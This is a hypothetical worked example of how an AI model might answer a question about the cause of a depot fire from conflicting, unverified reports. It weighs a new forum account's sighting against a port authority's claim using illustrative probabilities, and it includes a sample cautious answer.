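Suppose it is seven in the morning after the depot fire, and neither the volunteer nor the weapons analyst has posted anything yet. The port authority blames a pump, and the newspaper has quoted its unnamed dock worker. The owner of a new forum account, Nightferry, says they were on a ferry at about 2.10 and saw something fly in from the west and hit a tank. A user asks whether a drone caused the fire.

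Start with the earlier 10% chance of a strike. Suppose a post like this would appear after 20% of strikes and 4% of other fires, a likelihood ratio of 5. The post raises the probability to 36%, and the port authority's weak evidence for a pump failure lowers it to about 30%. If the dock worker is a second, independent witness whose report is equally strong, the probability rises to 68%. If the dock worker is Nightferry, it stays at about 30%. The model can't tell which is the case, so it shouldn't call a strike either likely or unlikely. It could answer:

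> Nobody has established the cause yet. The port authority blames a faulty pump but has published no evidence. One newspaper quotes an unnamed dock worker who heard an engine overhead. Someone with a new pseudonymous account on a local forum says they were on a ferry at about 2.10 and saw something fly in and hit a tank. These two witnesses may be the same person, and no video of the moment has appeared. A drone strike is a serious but unproven possibility. The ferry timetable or harbour camera footage could help establish what happened. This answer reflects reports available at 7 a.m.

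The answer includes the post because it gives a time and a vantage point that others can check. Writing "Witnesses saw a drone" would have turned one claimed sighting into several and added a drone that the post doesn't mention. Writing "Unverified rumours are circulating" would have left out the useful details. The answer treats the port authority and the forum account the same way, stating what each claims and what evidence each has offered. Each claim should link to its original source.

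The answer should depend on the question and on what the post claims. If the user asked why a drone had hit the depot, the answer should still begin with the fact that nobody has established the cause. If Nightferry had named a neighbour as the drone's pilot, the answer should leave out the name. If the post had warned of toxic smoke, the warning should come first, because closing the windows does little harm even if the post is wrong.

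Before sending any of this, the model should check the ferry timetable. If no ferry was running at 2.10, the model should include that in its answer and give the post much less weight. If one was, the post becomes only somewhat more credible, because a hoaxer could have read the timetable too.
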